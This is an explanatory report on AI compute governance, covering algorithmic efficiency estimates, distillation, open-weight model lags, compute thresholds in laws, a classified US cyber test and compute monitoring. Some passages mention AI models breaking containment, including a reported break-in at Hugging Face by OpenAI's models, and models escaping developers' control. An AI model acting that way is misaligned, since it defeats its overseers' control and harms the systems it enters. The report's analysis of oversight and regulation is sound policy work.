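A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute today would need 10^24 in about 4.2 years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, or in 2 years if it falls by a factor of 10. Today's training run would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for nine and a half months at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The later run would need 100 of the same chips for the same time.

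### Estimates from existing models

Most estimates of r come from comparing released models. Researchers can pick a level of ability, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute falls. They can also fit a statistical model that relates compute, ability and release date across many models. Either way, they need each model's training compute, which leading developers rarely publish.

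The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues and covers only pre-training. Epoch AI gives its 95 per cent range as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and a different group of colleagues, gives higher figures. Its main method produced an estimate of sixfold a year, a standard regression gave 20-fold, and direct comparison of models gave about 10-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 400-fold.

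The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. At each level of ability, the author, Aaron Scher, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute. He then averaged the slopes, weighting each level by his own judgement. A 60-fold annual fall means the requirement halves every two months. But Epoch AI lists his median estimate as 16-fold and his overall guess as 20-fold, so the 60-fold figure depends heavily on the weights. In a discussion of the estimate on the forum LessWrong, one commenter considered 60-fold too high but 3-fold too low.

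Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to match a model someone else has already built. The developer catching up can copy published methods and train on the older model's outputs, so catch-up should be faster than the leading developer's progress.

A single odd pair of models can also distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 244 million-fold a year. A much more likely explanation is that xAI used its compute inefficiently.

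### Estimates from experiments

Experiments on small models suggest slower progress. Ho's 2024 study implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of that gain by training small language models with and without particular improvements. Together, the improvements it tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding other studies' estimates for changes it hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to only about a factor of 76.

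Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets. At that scale, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold. Applying DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should increase data as fast as parameters reduces it another 3.7-fold, and everything else reduces it 2.6-fold, for a total of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

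That extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But if the pattern is right, r depends on how much compute the developer has. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. A group with a small cluster would gain much less from the same published methods than a company with a huge one.

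Scale can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI points out that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data is the likelier cause. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by training models on combinations of recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

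Patel and Han give reasons why their figure could be too low or too high for large models. Some improvements help only at large scale, which would make the figure too low. But careful data filtering may matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well, and that would make the figure too high. They also tested the models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, and a coding test might have given a different result.

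| Estimate | r | What it covers | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Pre-training of small models | 10.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Pre-training, extrapolated to larger models | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | Pre-training | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | Mostly pre-training | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | All training | 2 years |
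| MIRI | 60 | Catching up with existing models | 1.1 years |

Several other estimates are close to threefold, but they do not all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that one is about the compute needed for training, while another is based on the falling price of running open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has guessed fourfold.

The tenfold figure is Ho's current best guess, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. It is higher than his earlier estimates partly because it includes post-training, for which there is little public data. He doubts the figure himself because, at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs aren't all that different.

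For a state that can copy methods and has plenty of chips, an r of about 10 seems reasonable. For a small group training from scratch, that is probably much too high. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One H100, which is far better than a consumer chip, does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of its peak speed. By the formula, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only that much in about four years if r is 10, or eight if r is 3. But the formula assumes that the savings also apply at that small scale, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many don't.

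### Why the largest developers get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling compute requirements can spread a capability while preserving the lead of the biggest developers. They describe an access effect, in which more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, in which each developer can train a better model with the same budget.

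Suppose three developers can use 10^27, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP for a training run, a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP today, and the compute needed falls tenfold each year (r = 10). The largest developer can have the capability now, the middle one in two years and the smallest in four. By the time the smallest has it, the largest can train a model that would take 10^31 FLOP with today's methods.

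The cost of a given capability falls even faster than the compute it needs. Pilz and colleagues cite research which found that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with r = 3, this makes a capability about 4.2 times cheaper each year, and 100 times cheaper after 3.2 years.

The largest developers will therefore usually be the first to have a dangerous capability, so it matters most that they test for it and warn others. They may also be able to use their lead for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The evidence mostly supports the prediction that the largest developers will be first. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the biggest spenders on compute, were the first to complete AISI's cyber ranges. The case of Grok 4 suggests that the prediction holds better for companies' total resources than for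 single training runs.

A lead in capability loses its value once extra ability stops helping. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model gains almost nothing and smaller developers catch up. In direct competition, such as between attackers and defenders of a network, a slight advantage may continue to matter. Some threats favour the attacker even when the defender has a better model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with the help of a somewhat weaker protein-prediction model, for which even a very capable one can't easily find a cure.

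The argument assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. If large training runs benefit more, the smallest developer in the example would wait longer than four years. If it can download a finished model or learn from a stronger one, it might hardly have to wait.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only paid access to the teacher, not its weights. DistilBERT, an early example of a student model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 per cent as much compute to train.

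This breaks the link between a model's own training compute and its ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into a smaller model. For a student with 32 billion parameters, training on that much text takes:

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. The student was a Qwen model that Alibaba had already pre-trained. After distillation, it scored 62.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 71.5 per cent. A full count of the student's compute would include the Qwen model's pre-training, but not R1's.

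Small models distilled from a larger one lose much of its ability, and they lose more in some areas than in others. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 per cent on a mathematics benchmark but only 33.8 per cent on GPQA. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save much more compute than one that wants a generally capable model. For broad ability, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. A distilled model also needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. In addition, a company can withhold its best models from developers who would copy them.

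In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that distillation makes chip export controls insufficient to preserve an American military lead. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models.

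The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that he also alleged Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips. If both allegations are true, Kimi K3 is poor evidence that distillation can replace chips, because Moonshot also had the restricted chips. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

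### How far behind open-weight models are

Evaluators measure how fast capabilities spread by finding the older closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

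The American evaluation centre, CAISI (2026), found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro of about eight months, which put it close to GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put the lag at about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that weren't public. The gap varied widely between tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent, near GPT-5.5's 96. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language it scored 44 against 78, and on difficult hacking challenges an estimated 32 against 71.

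Kimi K3, from July, shows the same unevenness. It averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", one more than Opus 4.6, which suggests a lag of about five months. It did worse when UK AISI and CAISI asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

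Distillation could explain this. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on other subjects, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. If so, blocking a dangerous skill also makes it harder to copy. But nobody has tested this, and a developer that simply did less reinforcement learning on hacking would probably get similar results.

The most recent comparison of cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* from October, reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

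| Open-weight model | Evaluator and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | UK AISI and CAISI, "The Last Ones" | About 5 months (inferred from Opus 4.6's score) |
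| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI, cyber index | 6–7 months |

None of the AISI and CAISI evaluations gives the models' training compute, so they measure the lag in months but not in FLOP. Even a published figure for pre-training compute could mislead, because it would leave out post-training. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026), so the pre-training figure would be the same for both models.

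The lags still allow a rough check on r. Suppose an open-weight developer trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, which is about the gap Epoch AI estimates between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. Suppose also that both budgets grow fivefold a year and both developers have equally good methods. The follower then matches the leader's current model after:

lag in years = log 10 / log (5 × r)

This gives 10 months if r is 3, 7 months if r is 10 and 5 months if r is 60. The measured lags of 4 to 8 months fit the higher values of r better. But if distillation lets the follower use a third of the compute, r = 3 also gives a lag of about 5 months. Fast algorithmic progress and widespread copying would therefore produce similar results in these tests.

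It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI put the lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months for models since January 2026. Kimi K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released new models. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made distillation harder. If tighter chip rules are part of the cause, Elbaum's case against relying on export controls looks weaker.

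GPT-6 Astra was the first model to take over AISI's hardened network. If open-weight models remain four to nine months behind, one would match it between January and June 2027. This is only a projection from past lags, and AISI cautions that its own estimate of the lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in cyber ability.

Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An intelligence service could easily afford that, and a criminal group could perhaps rent it, but few individuals could. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index, a much larger gap than one would expect from a four-month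 lag.

An open-weight model can be dangerous without matching the most capable models, and anyone who runs it on their own hardware can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after Mozilla published the fixes but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

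## How do laws use compute thresholds, and how well do they sort models?

Laws mostly use compute thresholds, set at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, to decide which developers must test their models, protect them from theft or report what they find, rather than to ban or limit models. These thresholds identify the largest models of their time reasonably well, but they are much worse at separating dangerous models from harmless ones. When the US government set up a new security review in June 2026, it used a classified test of hacking ability instead of a compute threshold.

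### The main rules

| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Developers report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US rule on exporting model weights (January 2025) | 10^26 operations | Companies need a licence to export unpublished weights | The Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 and never enforced it |
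| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers publish safety information and report incidents; the larger ones also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
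| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | None; a classified cyber benchmark | Developers may give the government early access | In force |

The 2023 order also required companies to report computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed. Heim and Koessler found that an early draft of a Chinese AI law included training compute among its criteria for "critical AI". Proposed treaties, covered in a later section, would go further and cap training.

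No one had found that models become dangerous at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations. No known model had reached 10^26 when President Biden signed the 2023 order, so the order's threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3 as the first model estimated to have exceeded it. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. The order also covered training that companies were still planning, so the government may have received some reports before then.

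The export rule exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. This exemption works like the lower bound in the 1995 supercomputer study, since there is little point in restricting a model when foreign buyers can download a more powerful one. The rule's effective threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved.

The AI Act has the best provisions for correcting mistakes. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", but the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users, and it can change the threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, which the legislature would then have to pass.

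### How many models exceed the thresholds

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly because training budgets keep rising. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. They give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

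These figures are based on the assumption that the compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it will go to training released models. Models of different sizes are assumed to share that training compute in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If that pattern continues, a threshold near the top of the range one year will have many models above it a few years later.

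About 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of April 2025. If that number grows steadily toward the forecast range, it would be roughly 50 to 85 in December 2026. It is hard to check whether the forecast is on course because many leading developers keep their training compute secret.

Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. It counts models that share their pre-training, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one model, so a regulator who treated each release separately would have more to deal with. Epoch's data also cover only notable models. At least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, but Epoch considered only 156 of them notable.

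Neither forecast is a count of regulated models. Kumar and Manning point out that European and American rules would not apply to models available only in China, so their figures are too high as an estimate of regulators' workload. But the forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, and these companies may have duties of their own.

A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run each year through 2028. With Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the estimate for GPT-4o. The steady number of models would keep the regulator's work manageable. But a moving threshold could release a model from the rules while its abilities were still a security concern, because a model doesn't become less dangerous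 when someone trains a bigger one.

### Models on the wrong side

A false positive is a model above the threshold that lacks the dangerous capability, and a false negative is a model below it that has the capability. Few cases are certain, because compute figures are often estimates and evaluators have not given every model the same tests.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Evidence about its abilities |
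|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | About 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No | Scientists used a fine-tuned version to help design working viruses that infect bacteria |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | No | No | 71.5% on the GPQA Diamond science questions |
| GPT-4o | About 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No | 1.7 of 32 steps on AISI's simulated corporate network |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed, but very likely less than GPT-4.5 | Probably | Unclear | OpenAI treated it as High for biological risk |
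| GPT-4.5 | Between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably | OpenAI rated it medium for biological risk |

GPT-4o is a fairly clear false positive for cyber-attacks at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. R1 is a false negative only in a looser sense, because no one has shown that it was dangerous. But it scored much higher on GPQA than GPT-4o, which got about 50 per cent, and used about a tenth of the compute. A regulator relying on the threshold alone to find the most capable models of early 2025 would have missed R1.

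GPT-5 may have taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which would put it below the American threshold. If so, a rule based only on that number would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, which OpenAI considered more dangerous. The European threshold is lower and very likely covers both, but a low threshold also means that regulators have to deal with many models like GPT-4o.

Compute thresholds probably work better when a capability first appears than when it spreads. The models that first took over AISI's simulated networks came from companies with some of the largest compute budgets, and they probably exceeded both thresholds by a wide margin. Suppose that training a model able to take over a hardened network required 10^27 FLOP in the autumn of 2026. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, developers could train such a model below the American threshold from the autumn of 2027 and below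 the European one a year later. If it falls threefold a year, they could do so after about two and four years respectively. A threshold that was right for the first such model would then miss later ones with the same ability, though other defences may have improved by that time.

Every compute threshold also has gaps, whatever number it uses. A law may not apply to models that a company never releases, that are trained abroad, or that the country's own armed forces build. The AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Distillation can produce a strong model with little additional compute. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered some models distilled from larger ones.

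### Is a crude filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to be useful. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, outperformed within a year. By the formula in the first section, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the small Llama about 7 × 10^23, a fifth as much. Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a model after training or let it work longer on each problem. She preferred thresholds that change over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

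Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They agree that some models below a threshold could be dangerous, and that regulators need to update the threshold and may need to add other measures. But they argue that Hooker misunderstood what the thresholds are for and misdescribed the rules that already used them. They want regulators to use compute only as a first filter and to base safeguards on the results of later tests. They would sometimes allow precautionary safeguards based on compute, but only if the developer could drop them once they proved unnecessary.

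A first filter also has to work before a model exists, so it can't rely on capability tests or the number of users. Compute tracks cost too, so small companies mostly stay below the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that replacing compute thresholds with tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model could ruin start-ups with the expense, and that most of the tests would find nothing.

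Heim and Koessler's reply works well for false positives. If crossing a threshold leads only to an unnecessary round of tests, a company that spent tens of millions of dollars on training can probably afford them. The reply works less well for false negatives, because no one has to examine a model that the threshold missed. Heim and Koessler expect other rules, such as the lower threshold for biological models, to cover some of these.

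Transformer's article also relied on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That pattern is now less consistent, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 are the obvious exceptions. Hooker's warnings about post-training and run-time compute have held up better than her opponents expected, but they don't give regulators another measure to use before training.

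In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and questioned whether the law should regulate AI models by their cost and computation or by their actual risks. The bill would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

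The experts' *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took a position between Hooker's and that of Heim and Koessler. It called training compute the most attractive threshold based on a model's cost, but said it worked best in combination with other measures. It also recommended that lawmakers provide for replacing the measure itself, not just changing the number. Anthropic took a similar view when it endorsed SB 53, calling 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warning that the law might not cover some powerful models.

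### Regulating large companies instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies based on measures such as their annual spending on AI research and development, instead of regulating models based on their compute. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company works, including how it protects its secrets and uses unreleased models internally, rather than from the properties of any one model. A spending threshold would also be harder to avoid through better training methods, because a company that learned to train a strong model with a tenth of the compute would still be covered if it kept its research budget.

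Lawmakers in California and New York have partly adopted this approach by adding a revenue test to a compute threshold. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also has a revenue test, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Company size can also be misleading. The California experts warned against relying by default on measures such as the number of employees, because a small company may build a very capable model. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent about $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, far below the $1 billion a year that some proposals use for total research spending, and it had much less than $500 million in revenue. Yet its GLM-5.3 model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Z.ai may have grown a lot since 2025, but a size test based on the earlier figures would have excluded it. Revenue also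 makes no sense as a measure of an intelligence service or a state laboratory.

### Anthropic's bill and the 10^25 objection

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed combining the two approaches. A developer would be covered if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company said a capability threshold might make sense later, because the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall.

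Anthropic then showed a draft bill to members of Congress. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, attacked it in October, writing in a post that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he argued that the bill's 10^25 FLOP cutoff was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that large companies could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

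Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer a large training run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it takes about 7 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost around $14 million, which many start-ups could raise.

But under the framework, a start-up that spent $14 million on training would be covered only if it also passed the revenue or spending test. The draft bill may differ from the framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps the size test, the objection about small companies mostly fails, because a start-up would not be covered until it had half a billion dollars in revenue or a billion-dollar research budget.

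With a size test in place, the compute threshold exempts fewer additional companies, mainly large ones that use other developers' models or train only small models. Raising it to 10^27 FLOP would exempt more companies, including large developers that used a more efficient method to reach a dangerous capability a year or two after the leaders. Heim and Koessler list better training methods as a reason to lower a threshold. Their reasons to raise one include evidence that the models above it are harmless and a growing number of small companies above it.

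Other critics thought the bill was too weak. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, defined as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

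This third kind of threshold is based on harm, and Cimino said Anthropic had taken it from California law. thezvi objects that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would not have met it. Cimino said the draft does require developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. So under the bill, developers would have to report such a break-in, but it probably would not be grounds for halting the model.

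Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. Most of the reactions thezvi collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* are harsher, and many concern the bill's override of state laws. Cimino said Anthropic would revise that part.

### A classified capability test

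Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not mention an amount of compute. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.

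Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. They can also decline, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing or approval requirement.

In principle, the order's capability test avoids the errors in the table above. A distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP could qualify if its hacking skills were strong enough, and a huge model with poor hacking skills would not. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. Like any capability test, it also gives the government no warning before a model is trained.

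The White House finished its testing framework by early August and has kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies do not have to say whether they took part, and no one has to publish the results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". An NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

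Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that only part of the process is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that the NSA labels models using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", and that developers can opt out only of the second step, which is giving access.

Even that choice may be less free than it looks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that while officials were developing the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's leading models for nineteen days. She thinks companies have probably concluded that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She is inferring their motives, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose its main products for almost three weeks would have good reason to cooperate.

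The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a separate concern that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, no outside expert can notice. The federation proposes that the evaluations be assessed by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision.

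There is a reasonable case for secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which is valuable for both attack and defence and which a state would want to keep private anyway. A public benchmark could also reveal which attack methods the NSA considers most important, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold.

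These reasons apply much more strongly to the test than to the threshold. De Mooy points out that the government has long published its export control limits, such as processor speeds and encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified. OpenAI's public definition of a Critical model suggests that a capability threshold can also be described in words without revealing any test questions.

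The supercomputer rules of 1984 were unpublished, and manufacturers came to regard them as arbitrary, which is a reason not to keep a capability threshold secret. A published capability threshold would still be vaguer than one based on processor speed, but developers would know roughly what the government was looking for.

Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would keep the capability test and make access compulsory. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that the NSA director would share guidance with developers after testing a model, but could not stop its release or force them to fix any problems the tests found.

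Even with compulsory access, the government would have to decide which models to test. It can easily find the products of a few well-known American companies, but it is much less likely to know about a model that a foreign state or an unfamiliar company is training in private, and no one can run a benchmark on a model before finding it. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capabilities, followed by classified tests of the models it picks out. This is close to the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. A compute screen would depend on developers reporting their training runs honestly or on the government being able to detect them.

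## What can compute monitoring detect?

Compute monitoring can probably find a data centre big enough to train a leading model within a month, unless its owner works hard to hide it. It is much worse at finding small clusters, and no one can yet check independently how many operations a training run used. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American and European compute rules have relied on developers' self-reported figures.

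Most proposals combine several kinds of monitoring, because each has different gaps.

| Layer | What it observes | Maturity | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registries | Who owns the chips | Partial records exist; a full registry is only a proposal | Resale and smuggling |
| Cloud providers' records and customer checks | Who rents chips, and for how long | Providers already keep the records; they don't pool them | Developers with their own data centres |
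| Satellites and power meters | Buildings with heavy cooling and power use | In use for large sites | Sites below about 10 megawatts (MW) |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Early commercial use | Few chips covered so far |
| Usage records on chips | What a chip has computed | No working prototype | Years of development |
| Inspections | Chips, records and buildings | Long used in nuclear arms control; untried for AI on a large scale | Needs the owner's consent |

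### How large a training run looks from outside

Rearranging the earlier hardware formula gives the time that a training run takes:

time = FLOP / (chips × useful FLOP/s)

At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and a cluster of 1,000 would reach 10^24 in the same time.

| Training compute | H100s needed for a 29-day run | Power | What a satellite would show |
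|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A very large industrial site |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building |
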